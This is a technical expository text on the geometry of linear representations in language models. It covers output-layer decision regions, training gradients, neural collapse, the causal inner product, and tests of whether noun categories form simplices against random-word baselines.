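Let $w_k$ be the unembedding row for the first token of option $k$'s name, and let $h$ be the hidden state. The logit of option $k$ is $w_k \cdot h$, so $k$ has a higher logit than $j$ when $(w_k - w_j) \cdot h > 0$. The hidden states where the two logits are equal form a flat surface through the origin, perpendicular to $w_k - w_j$. With fifteen options, the region where $k$ has the highest logit is bounded by up to fourteen such surfaces, one for each other option. If the output layer also adds a bias to each logit, the surfaces stay flat but need not pass through the origin.

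Because its sides are flat, the region has no dents, so if two last-layer hidden states both lead to the calendar, any weighted average of them does too. This isn't guaranteed in earlier layers, where the average of two states that lead to the calendar could lead to another tool after the remaining layers process it.

If the fifteen tool names begin with different tokens, the output layer's rows for those tokens are by construction a linear probe for the model's choice. This fails when two names share a first token, for example if get_weather and get_time both begin with the token "get". The model's preference between the two full names then depends on probabilities at several positions, each with its own hidden state, so no single set of rows can be used to compare the names.

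*OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this linear scoring to agents that alternate between written reasoning, tool calls and the results of those calls. Just before the agent names a tool, the output layer gives each available tool $a$ the score $w_a \cdot h$, where $h$ is the last-layer hidden state and $w_a$ is the tool's row in the output layer. *OLIVIA* replaces these fixed rows with adjustable ones and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. After each call, it updates the chosen tool's row according to whether that tool was a correct choice. It also favours tools whose value is still uncertain, because it gets feedback only on the tools it tries.

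On four tool-use benchmarks, the system improved as it worked through the tasks and did better than the unmodified agent. This suggests that the last-layer state contains information about the right tool that the original rows don't fully use, though part of the gain could come from learning which tools a benchmark requires most often. The result concerns the last layer, and whether a model separates its options along directions in earlier layers is an open question. Training is the main way the output layer could cause such separation.

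### How training pushes hidden states apart

Language models learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token. If option $y$ is correct, the loss is

$$L = -\,w_y \cdot h + \log \sum_k e^{w_k \cdot h}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the hidden state gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, w_k,$$

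where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives option $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Training moves against the gradient. The push on the hidden state is therefore

$$w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,(w_y - w_k).$$

The hidden state moves towards the correct row and away from the others, most strongly from those with the highest probabilities. If the model gives the calendar 60%, the calculator 30% and the weather service 10%, and the calculator is correct, the push is $0.6\,(w_\text{calculator} - w_\text{calendar}) + 0.1\,(w_\text{calculator} - w_\text{weather})$. Most of this push separates the calculator from the calendar, the wrong tool with the highest probability.

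If the model assigns equal probability to all fifteen tools, the push for tool $y$ is its row minus the average row. The fifteen possible pushes sum to zero. They point from the centre of a simplex to its corners, unless one row lies in the flat space through the others. Training also moves the rows. The gradient for row $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,h$, so the correct row moves towards the hidden state and the others move away from it.

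Training, however, changes hidden states only indirectly, through the model's weights, and a weight change that helps one prompt affects many others. The formula shows how a hidden state would have to move to reduce the loss on a single prompt, but the rest of the network may not be able to produce that movement.

Some prompts also have more than one acceptable answer. If tool $k$ follows the same prompt in a fraction $q_k$ of training examples, the average push is $\sum_k (q_k - p_k)\, w_k$, which vanishes once the model's probabilities match the data. The representation of a request that could reasonably go to either the calendar or the email tool should therefore end up between the two, and a probe that misclassifies it may be detecting that the model splits its probability between them.

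### Fifteen options on a circle and on a simplex

The rivals' scores depend on how the rows are arranged. If each of the fifteen rows has length 1 and the hidden state equals the correct row, the correct option scores 1 and each rival scores the cosine of the angle between its row and the correct one.

If fifteen rows are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring rows are 24 degrees apart, so the closest other option scores $\cos 24^\circ = 0.914$, only 0.086 below the top score. If the rows form a regular simplex, every other option scores $-1/14$, which is 1.07 below the top score. The table also includes fifteen perpendicular rows for comparison.

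| Arrangement of the rows | Dimensions | Gap to nearest rival | Distance to nearest boundary | Hidden-state length needed for 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0.086 | 0.21 | 61 |
| Perpendicular | 15 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 7.2 |
| Regular simplex | 14 | 1.07 | 0.73 | 6.8 |

The rows are a perfect linear probe in all three arrangements, so probe accuracy is the same for each. The arrangements differ in how large a disturbance it takes to change the winner. On the circle, a disturbance of length 0.21 towards a neighbour is enough, while on the simplex it takes 0.73.

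The last column follows from the softmax. With the rows on a simplex, a hidden state of length $s$ along the correct option's row gives that option a probability of $1/(1 + 14e^{-1.07s})$, which reaches 99% at about $s = 6.8$. With the rows on a circle, the same length gives the correct option only 43% and each of its two neighbours 24%, and the hidden state has to be nine times as long to reach 99%.

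Most current models limit the length of the hidden state by rescaling it before the output layer so that its coordinates have a typical size of 1. With 4,096 coordinates, this gives a length of about 64 before any learned scaling. A length of 61 is therefore possible, but nearly all of the state would lie in the plane of the circle, leaving little for scoring the rest of the vocabulary.

No arrangement of fifteen unit rows has a larger worst-case gap than the regular simplex. The squared length of the sum of the rows can't be negative, so the average cosine between two different rows is at least $-1/14$, and the largest cosine can't be below the average. But the simplex's gap is only 1.07, compared with 1.00 for perpendicular rows. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are already almost perpendicular, so turning them into an exact simplex would widen the gap only slightly. Fifteen perpendicular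 rows of equal length also become a regular simplex when we subtract their average from each row, and subtracting the same vector from every row doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Finding a simplex among output rows is therefore weak evidence that training arranged them, so measurements on nouns need a comparison with random words.

The circle and the simplex also behave differently when a hidden state moves in a straight line from one option to another. If the tools are numbered in order around the circle, the path from tool 1 to tool 8 crosses the regions where tools 2 to 7 each score highest. On the simplex, the path from corner 1 to corner 8 leaves the other thirteen scores at $-1/14$. Tools 1 and 8 both score 0.46 at the midpoint, so no third tool ever scores highest. An experimenter can test for this difference by moving hidden states gradually from one tool's mean to another's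 and checking whether other tools score highest along the way.

### Options that can never win

Some arrangements of rows in the output layer prevent an option from ever winning outright. For example, if three options have rows $-u$, $0$ and $u$, their scores are $-t$, $0$ and $t$, where $t = u \cdot h$. The middle option loses to one of the outer options unless $t = 0$, in which case all three tie.

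The same is true of any row that is a weighted average of other rows, since its score is the same average of their scores and can't exceed the highest of them. A bias can let the middle option win. If it subtracts 1/2 from the score of each outer option, the middle one wins whenever $t$ lies between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. The probe that separated fifteen points on a line in the opening section worked this way, with a bias of $-k^2/2$ for option $k$. But many language models have no bias in the output layer, as Wu and Papyan (2024) note in *Linguistic Collapse*.

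A model without an output bias can compensate by keeping one coordinate of the hidden state constant and letting the output rows use it as a bias. The rows then need a second dimension and no longer lie on a line. Fifteen options can therefore lie on a line in a middle layer, where a probe may have a bias, but their output rows cannot if the output layer has no bias and every option must be able to get the highest logit.

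Two dimensions are enough for any one of the fifteen tools to score highest, as the circle shows, but not for every pair to tie for the highest score. Suppose the calendar and the email tool lie on opposite sides of the circle. A non-zero hidden state that gives them equal scores has to point midway between them, on one side or the other, where some other tool scores higher, so the model can't favor both the calendar and the email tool over all the others.

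Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, calculated how many dimensions a model needs to represent prompts after which $k$ tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. They assumed that the model can produce whatever hidden states suit the task best. Under that assumption, $2k$ dimensions are enough to represent every possible set of $k$ tokens, whatever the vocabulary size. For example, a single certain answer needs two dimensions, and an even split between any two tokens needs four.

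The proof treats the rows as corners of a solid. A set of tokens can tie for the highest score, ahead of all others, when their rows form a face of the solid. On a polygon, only neighbouring corners share an edge, so two tokens can tie for first place only if their corners are neighbours. On a simplex, every set of corners forms a face, so any group of tools can tie for first place. The model can produce this tie by using the sum of those tools' rows as its hidden state. If the rows are unit vectors that form a regular simplex, each tool in the group then scores 1.07 higher than every tool outside it.

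Zucchet and colleagues also show that if hidden states can be slightly off target, the number of dimensions required is still proportional to $k$, but with an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size divided by $k$. Ambiguous prompts are also harder to learn, because early in training the gap between possible and impossible tokens grows at a rate of $1/k$. Two dimensions are enough only if the model is always certain, and it needs more if it must be able to split its probability between arbitrary pairs of tools. Together with the circle's tiny gap, these results are a better argument for spreading options out than linear decodability alone.

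### Neural collapse and its conditions

In some networks, training does produce a regular simplex. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training classifiers that no longer made errors on the training examples. They observed four changes together and called them neural collapse. The last-layer hidden states of each class moved towards their mean, and the class means, measured from the overall average, approached a regular simplex. Each class's row in the output layer lined up with its mean. As a result, the output layer came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to the hidden state.

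The calculation above suggests why. Once every training example is classified correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by widening the gaps between scores. For vectors of a given length, a regular simplex makes the smallest gap as large as possible. Any variation within a class that brings examples closer to a boundary increases the loss.

Researchers first saw neural collapse in image classifiers, under conditions that Wu and Papyan list. The number of classes must not exceed the number of dimensions plus one, or the simplex won't fit. Each class must have the same number of examples, and similar inputs must have the same label. Training must continue well after errors reach zero.

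Language models meet none of these conditions if each vocabulary token counts as a class. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, far more than the number of dimensions in its hidden states. Some tokens are much more common than others. In TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, over half of the texts begin with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continue with a comma, so the same context has different labels. And most models are trained for only a few passes over their data.

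Wu and Papyan tested how much of neural collapse occurs in language models. They trained 230 small models on TinyStories, varying width, depth, length of training and regularisation. The largest had 205 million parameters. Each model chose among 29,233 tokens using hidden states of between 64 and 1,024 numbers.

Larger models and longer training reduced the variation within each class relative to the distance between classes. The class means also spread more evenly over a sphere, and the output layer's predictions more often matched the class with the nearest mean. With so many classes, the means could not approach a regular simplex. The average cosine between them fell to about 0.001, but the cosines became more uneven as models grew, so particular pairs of tokens accounted for a growing share of the remaining overlap.

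The output rows also did not line up with the class means, and larger models did not consistently do better. This matters for finding a tool's direction. The row for "calendar" determines which hidden states the output layer scores highly for that token, whereas the class mean is the average hidden state across calendar prompts. In language models these can be different directions even at the last layer, just as a feature's reading and writing vectors can differ.

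Fifteen tools are easier to keep apart than a whole vocabulary, because they need only fourteen dimensions and a developer could train a model on equal numbers of requests per tool, each with a clear answer. Ordinary training data are unlikely to be so balanced. Wu and Papyan cite earlier work in which the output rows of rare classes could merge when other classes had many more examples. Tools that rarely occur in training might similarly have very similar directions.

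Collapse on training data may not extend to new inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that an image classifier's hidden states collapsed on its training images but not to the same degree on test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training data went with worse test performance. Wu and Papyan found a more encouraging relationship in language models, though they tested only one small architecture. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, the agreement between the output layer and the nearest-mean rule accounted for about half of the variation in loss on new text. Even if a model's hidden states for its training prompts formed a regular simplex, that would not show that its hidden states for new requests fall at the corners.

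### Shared directions from the training objective

Neural collapse treats each class as separate, but tokens also share properties. "King" differs from "queen" roughly as "man" differs from "woman". Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, asked why the vectors representing such differences should be parallel.

In their simplified model of language, a few two-valued concepts determine the next token. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". As in a real model, the probability of a token depends on the product of a hidden state and the token's row.

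One part of their argument needs only the logarithm of a probability ratio. For any context $h$ that leaves gender open, the log ratio of "queen" to "king" is $h \cdot (w_\text{queen} - w_\text{king})$. Suppose that gender is independent of the other concepts, so that this ratio is the same for "woman" and "man". Then

$$h \cdot \big[(w_\text{queen} - w_\text{king}) - (w_\text{woman} - w_\text{man})\big] = 0$$

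for every such context. The two differences must therefore agree in every dimension that these contexts span. They can still disagree in other dimensions.

Contexts that settle the gender can affect those other dimensions in a different way. They make one of the two tokens impossible, and the model can only approach a probability of zero by making the difference in logits ever larger. Jiang and colleagues study this part of training in isolation, using a simpler exponential loss and holding the hidden states fixed. Gradient descent then has to separate the same two hidden states for every pair of words. It converges each time to the direction with the widest margin, so the difference between the two words' vectors becomes parallel across all pairs. If the hidden states are also trained, and the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the hidden states comes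 to point in the same direction too.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, directions that should match had average cosines between 0.97 and 1.00. The fit was looser in LLaMA-2, where differences between rows were partly aligned for pairs of words that differed in the same concept and almost perpendicular for pairs that differed in different concepts. The difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was also closer to the matching difference between tokens than to unrelated ones, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations.

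Under this theory, fifteen tools could fit in only four dimensions, because its concepts have two values each and four binary concepts have sixteen combinations. The tools would sit at corners of a four-dimensional cube, with one direction for, say, "uses the internet" and another for "changes the user's data". With unit rows, tools that differ in a single concept would be 0.5 apart in score, compared with 0.086 for the circle and 1.07 for the simplex. This arrangement is as linear as the theory requires, but no tool has its own dimension. Pushing the state towards one tool would also raise the scores of tools with similar properties.

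Training may also fail to reach the perfect alignment that Jiang and colleagues derive. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied how alignment changes during training for two binary concepts, such as shape and colour. They measured the cosine between the shape direction found among red objects and the one found among blue objects. In a deep image network, this cosine rose and fell during training and then settled well below 1.

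Their formula for the cosine is $(1 - \nu)/(1 + \nu)$, where $\nu$ is the strength of the component that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the component that depends on shape alone. The truth directions of Bürger and colleagues follow the same formula when $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular. Truth replaces shape, the presence of "not" replaces colour, and $\nu = \|t_P\|^2/\|t_G\|^2$. If the two vectors are equally long, $\nu$ is 1 and the cosine is 0, which is why a probe fitted on affirmative statements could be useless on negated ones.

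Yang and colleagues also solved for the final cosine in a simple linear network trained with squared error. It depends on $\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}$, where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the same ratios measured in the inputs and in the training targets. If both are 0.25, the final cosine is $(1 - 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6$. If either is zero, alignment becomes perfect. Their theory predicts that a network's nonlinear functions weaken alignment, and they found signs of this in Gemma 4, a recent language model. They haven't extended these results to cross-entropy loss or to categories with many options.

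### Does the architecture require directions?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, make the stronger claim that linear representations follow from how a transformer is built, whatever happens in training. A transformer's parts communicate through linear operations, such as the unembedding matrix and the step in which attention copies information from one token to another. They argue that a feature passing through such an operation must occupy the same subspace in every context.

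Their theorem applies to features they call communicable. A communicable feature has to take the same value in at least two contexts, and it has to be linearly decodable. For the output layer, the second condition is that some fixed weighting $\phi$ of the logits gives a number that depends only on the feature's value:

$$\phi^\top W_U\, h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c.$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $f(c)$ is the value of the feature in context $c$, and $g$ turns that value into a number. The proof combines $\phi$ and $W_U$ into a vector $w = W_U^\top \phi$. Contexts with the same feature value have the same product $w \cdot h(c)$, so their vectors $h(c)$ can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the relevant information lies in a subspace determined by $w$.

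The theorem assumes most of what it is meant to explain. Its condition is that a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates gives the feature, and those weights already supply the direction. The theorem doesn't show that any particular feature, such as a choice of tool, meets this condition, or that *all* information about the feature lies in the subspace the weights define. In BERT, for example, some information about people's professions remained outside the subspace that a linear classifier used.

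The condition is also too loose as written, because it allows $\phi$ to be zero and $g$ to give 0 for every value. Any feature that takes the same value in two contexts then counts as communicable, even though $w$ is zero and picks out no direction. We could require $g$ to give each option a different number, but a single weighted sum would then have to identify all fifteen tools. The output layer doesn't require this, because it computes fifteen scores and compares them.

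Another proof correctly shows that $K$ options need at most $K - 1$ dimensions, but it includes the false claim that linearly separable options must form a simplex, with none in the flat space through the others. Fifteen points on a circle are a counterexample. They all lie in one plane, yet a straight line can separate any one of them from the other fourteen.

Their experiment is more informative than the theorem. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, which has 97 possible answers. They replaced the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network (an MLP). While the transformer trained, they also trained a linear probe on its hidden states without letting the probe influence it. In one run, the nonlinear output layer reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while the probe reached only about 20%. In other runs, the hidden states formed circles,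 and the probe succeeded in all of those runs and no others.

A probe accuracy of 20% is far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the hidden states contained some linearly readable information. But a model can make a 97-way choice accurately without storing most of the answer in a linearly readable form. If the transformer had kept its usual linear output layer, that layer would itself have been a successful linear probe.

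Saurez and colleagues present this as a point against explanations that rely on training alone, but it doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues, whose theory also assumes a linear output layer. It matters more for the middle layers, because later layers process their hidden states through attention and MLPs, which are nonlinear. The run with 20% probe accuracy therefore resembles a middle layer more than the usual last layer. Saurez and colleagues themselves exclude features that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, since that step isn't linear.

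They also tested multi-way categories in existing models. They took the hidden state of a class name, such as a country's name, subtracted the average over all the names, and used the result as a direction to classify examples that don't contain the name. In LLaMA3-8B, this sorted animals into six biological classes with 84% accuracy and emotional sentences into six emotions with 52%, where guessing would get 17%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best attention head for each task. Still, this is better evidence for multi-way directions than the theorem is, because the directions come from names alone and work on descriptions. The evidence concerns properties of the text, however, and doesn't show how a model chooses.

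The direction may also account for only a small part of how a concept's representation varies. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and then into prompts that stressed, for instance, its category or emotional associations. They measured how each word's hidden state moved at three depths in each of 23 models. The direction that explained the most movement accounted for only 7% to 15% of it. This is compatible with a feature having a fixed direction, because everything perpendicular to that direction can change. But it means that a direction estimated from one kind of prompt may include a good deal of movement that comes from the prompt.

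### From the last layer to the middle layers

The gradient argument also applies to earlier layers, but more weakly. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the hidden state it received, so the last hidden state, leaving aside the final rescaling, is the state at layer $l$ plus everything the later layers add. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the state at layer $l$ is the gradient at the last layer plus terms that pass back through the later layers.

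The part of the training signal that passes straight back points towards the correct output row and away from its rivals. On its own, it would give the middle layers some tendency to separate the fifteen tools along the same directions as the output layer. The other terms depend on the prompt, because the later layers are nonlinear. They can point elsewhere, for example towards an input that makes a later layer add the correct row. A middle layer could then separate the tools along directions unrelated to their names, or not separate them at all. Steering experiments that compare a tool's direction with its output direction can distinguish some of these cases.

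Lee and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for linear representations comes from layers the theory doesn't cover. Theoretical studies such as the one by Jiang and colleagues define a token's probability as the softmax of a hidden state times an unembedding row, so their results hold only for the last hidden state. Experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in earlier layers. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for six properties, including hallucination and sycophancy, worked best at layer 15. Probes for places and dates stopped improving about halfway through the models. Many known nonlinear representations, by contrast, come from the last layer.

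Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem. Part of it may arise because the theory concerns concepts that distinguish one possible next token from another, while most of the experiments concern properties of the text. The last layer doesn't have to preserve the sentiment of a review if the next token doesn't depend on it, so a decline towards the last layer isn't surprising. This difference doesn't explain why the middle layers, whose outputs feed into nonlinear computations, store sentiment along a direction.

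A tool choice should behave differently from sentiment. Just before the model writes the tool's name, the choice is the next token, so a probe for it should be most accurate at the last layer. The useful measurements are the first layer at which the probe is more accurate than the words of the request alone would allow, and whether the probe's directions at that layer resemble the differences between the tools' rows in the output matrix.

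## Noun categories as corner points, and the comparison with random words

Kiho Park and coauthors first described how a binary concept, such as gender, can have a direction in the output layer. In a second paper, they argued that the options of a noun category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a simplex in that layer. The corners are weak evidence, because groups of random words form them too. Better evidence is that a vector estimated from some of a category's words also fits the held-out words.

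### Concepts defined by pairs of words

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a binary concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" for gender. The concept has a direction in the output layer if the differences between the paired unembedding rows, such as $u_\text{woman} - u_\text{man}$ and $u_\text{queen} - u_\text{king}$, are all parallel. It is a reading direction because the hidden state's dot product with it gives the log ratio of the probability of "queen" to that of "king", up to a positive factor.

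Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable.

Steering adds a writing direction to the hidden state. For gender, this should raise the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the ratio of "roi" to "king", so the writing direction has to be perpendicular to the reading directions of all separable concepts. Prompts that differ only in the gender they lead the model to expect are hard to find, so Park, Choe and Veitch calculate the direction from the output rows instead of comparing such prompts. This calculation requires a suitable measure of angle.

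### The causal inner product

The probabilities don't determine the angles between output rows. If we multiply every output row by an invertible matrix $A$ and every hidden state by the inverse of its transpose, all the logits stay the same, but these angles generally change. Yao and colleagues therefore describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

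Park, Choe and Veitch choose a measure under which separable concepts are perpendicular, and call it a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the output rows, and let $a$ and $b$ be the reading directions of two separable concepts. If the writing directions are $\Sigma^{-1}a$ and $\Sigma^{-1}b$, the covariance across the vocabulary between words' scores on the two is

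$$(\Sigma^{-1}a)^\top\, \Sigma\, (\Sigma^{-1}b) = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b.$$

By assumption this is zero, so $a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b$ can serve as the inner product. The assumption also allows other inner products, with as many free parameters as the space has dimensions. Park, Choe and Veitch use the simplest and say they have no principle for choosing among them.

Using this product is the same as rescaling the space and then measuring angles in the ordinary way. The rescaling, called whitening, replaces each row $u_y$ with

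$$g_y = \Sigma^{-1/2}(u_y - \bar u),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average row. It shrinks the directions in which the vocabulary varies a lot and stretches those in which it varies little, until the spread is the same in every direction.

Suppose the rows have only two coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1, and the reading directions are $(2, 1)$ for gender and $(2, -1)$ for language. The ordinary cosine between these directions is 0.6. Whitening halves the first coordinate, giving $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are perpendicular. The writing direction for gender is $\Sigma^{-1}(2, 1) = (0.5, 1)$. Adding it to a hidden state raises the gender score by 2 and leaves the language score unchanged, while adding the reading direction raises the gender score by 5 and the language score by 3.

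Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 binary concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most were grammatical, such as singular and plural, and four were pairs of languages. For every concept except the thing-to-part concept, the difference between the two words in a pair aligned with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. Most concepts were nearly perpendicular to each other under the causal inner product. The exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as different verb forms. Capitalization also overlapped with the language pairs that included English or German, perhaps because German capitalizes all its nouns.

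They also steered the model by adding multiples of the gender vector to the last hidden state. After the words "Long live the", a small multiple made "Queen" the most likely next word instead of "king", and a larger multiple made it "queen". At the last hidden state, the change in each log ratio is the dot product of the added vector with a difference of rows, so the result follows from the geometry of the rows and doesn't show how earlier layers arrive at "king".

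### Vectors for concepts without an opposite

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that this method works only for binary concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. The method therefore doesn't apply to "is an animal", which has no opposite word, or to a category with four options, which has no natural pair.

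Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from sets of words instead. The feature "is an animal" corresponds to all the animal words in the vocabulary. Adding its vector $v$ to a (whitened) hidden state should make animal words more likely without favouring any of them over the others. The log ratio of "dog" to "cat" changes by $v \cdot (g_\text{dog} - g_\text{cat})$, which therefore has to be zero. All animal words must have the same product with $v$, and by the same reasoning so must all other words. With a suitable choice of origin and length,

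$$v_\text{animal} \cdot g_y = \begin{cases} \|v_\text{animal}\|^2 & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The vector's length is how far the animal words lie from the origin in its direction. If we knew only each feature's direction, we could not subtract one feature from another, because the result would depend on the lengths we chose for the vectors.

Now take mammals, a subset of animals. The product of $v_\text{mammal} - v_\text{animal}$ with any non-animal word is zero, so this difference only separates mammals from other animals. The animal vector must not affect that separation, or else it would be partly a mammal vector. Park and colleagues conclude that

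$$v_\text{animal} \cdot (v_\text{mammal} - v_\text{animal}) = 0.$$

The vector for a subordinate concept is therefore its parent's vector plus a perpendicular part. If the animal vector has length 1, and mammals and birds each add a part of length 1 that is perpendicular to the animal vector and to the other's added part, the mammal and bird vectors have a cosine of 0.5. Two calendar tools, one for reading events and one for creating them, could similarly share a calendar component. That component would help the model choose between calendar tools and other tools, but only the remaining parts could distinguish the two calendar tools.

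A category is represented as the polytope whose corners are the vectors of its options. Park and colleagues prove that this polytope is a simplex if the model can produce every possible split of probability among the options. If three options lay on a line, moving along that line to make the third more likely would also change the ratio between the probabilities of the first two. The proof's assumption may not hold for a model choosing among fifteen tools.

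### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested this on WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of broader and narrower concepts. They kept the concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. They repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B and got similar results.

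The experiment used a variant of linear discriminant analysis to estimate the vector for each concept. This method starts from the average of the word vectors in the concept but gives less weight to directions in which they differ, because the theory requires every word in the concept to have the same inner product with the concept's vector. The plain average gave more scattered results.

The vector for each concept was estimated from 70% of its words, and the other 30% were measured along it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for words that don't. The held-out words averaged close to 1 for most concepts, and random words averaged close to 0. When the output layer's rows were shuffled among the tokens, so that "dog" might get the row for "Tuesday", the held-out words also averaged close to 0. The output layer therefore places words of the same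 kind together, which it does not do for arbitrary groups of words.

They also calculated how adding the vector for a contrast between two broad classes would change the log ratios between words.

| Contrast added | Change between words of the two classes | Narrower contrast | Change between words of the narrower classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
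| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The narrower contrasts barely change on average, as predicted, but their standard deviations (after the ± signs) are above 1. A shift of 1.22 in a log ratio multiplies the odds between two words by 3.4, so a push from plant to animal can strongly favour one particular mammal over one reptile. The table has the same limit as the king and queen experiment, because its figures follow from the rows alone.

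The cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to zero throughout the hierarchy, meaning they were nearly perpendicular. This was not true without whitening, so the right angles depend on the choice of inner product.

### Random categories also have corners

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same code to other groups of words. The results for emotions looked much like those for animals, except that joy appeared perpendicular to sadness rather than opposite. Five groups of random, unrelated objects also formed a simplex. A reader then found that tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary formed simplices too, though their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

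We should expect this in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fifteen points form a simplex unless one of them lies in the flat space through the other fourteen. That flat space is part of the subspace spanned by the fourteen vectors, which has at most 14 dimensions. A random vector in 2,048 dimensions has, on average, only 14/2,048, or 0.7%, of its squared length in any given 14-dimensional subspace, so the fifteenth point is almost as far from the flat space as it could be.

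The simplex will also be nearly regular. The cosine between two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{2048} = 0.022$. If the vectors all have length 1, the distances between them vary by only about 1%. A plot whose axes run through the estimated vectors doesn't help, because any linearly independent vectors will appear as corners in it.

Whitening makes near-perpendicular angles even more likely because it gives the vocabulary equal variance in each of the $d$ dimensions. The average squared length of a row is then $d$, and so is the average of $(g_i \cdot g_j)^2$ over all pairs of tokens. If the rows have roughly equal lengths, a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is again 0.022 for Gemma. This holds for both trained and untrained rows. One commenter on the post predicted that random output matrices would give mostly the same results.

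This also affects *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of effects across languages. It uses the causal inner product to test whether pairs of concepts are separable and treats values near zero as a sign that they are, but unrelated random vectors would also give values near zero.

Even the right angle between parent and child can arise without any meaning. Suppose that whitened word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and take the average of each group as its vector. Let a parent group have $n$ words, of which $m$ form the child group. Then

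$$v_\text{parent} \cdot v_\text{child} = \frac{m}{mn} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad v_\text{parent} \cdot v_\text{parent} = \frac{n}{n^2} = \frac{1}{n},$$

so $v_\text{parent} \cdot (v_\text{child} - v_\text{parent}) = 0$. The same right angle would appear for a "child" made up of dog, sandwich and running inside a "parent" that adds France, scientist and diamond.

### What the controls answer

Park replied under the post, agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described the new ones in a revised version of the paper. He also said that the plot of joy and sadness contained no estimate of the joy vector. When he estimated both vectors from the post's word lists, their cosine was 0.22. The theory predicts a substantial positive cosine for two options that share a parent, here emotion. The two vectors are far from parallel, but their cosine is about ten times the typical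 value for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. A positive cosine also doesn't prevent steering from joy to sadness and back, a concern raised in the post, because one can add or subtract the difference $v_\text{joy} - v_\text{sadness}$. Subtracting the joy vector alone need not produce sadness.

One of the new controls replaced each concept's parent with a random concept. The cosine was then far from zero, which Park took as evidence that the right angles do not come merely from having many dimensions. But unrelated vectors would also give a cosine far from zero. If $c$ and $p$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $c - p$ and $p$ is −0.71. The control shows that not every pair of vectors gives zero, but random vectors would produce the same contrast between true and random parents as long as the child's words were a subset of the true parent's.

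The next control shuffled the rows, and the right angles remained. Park and colleagues attribute this to the parent's words including the child's, as the calculation above suggests. They then estimated each vector from a separately drawn 70% of its words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine stayed close to zero with the original rows but moved to around −0.2 with shuffled rows.

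We can check that number with the perpendicular word vectors from before. The dot product of the two sample averages is still about $1/n$, but the squared length of the parent's average rises to $1/(0.7n)$ because it averages fewer words. If the parent has twice as many words as the child, the expected cosine is −0.24, so the shuffled result is about what meaningless words should give. Real animal words give a different result because they have something in common, which makes the averages of two samples similar even where the samples contain different words.

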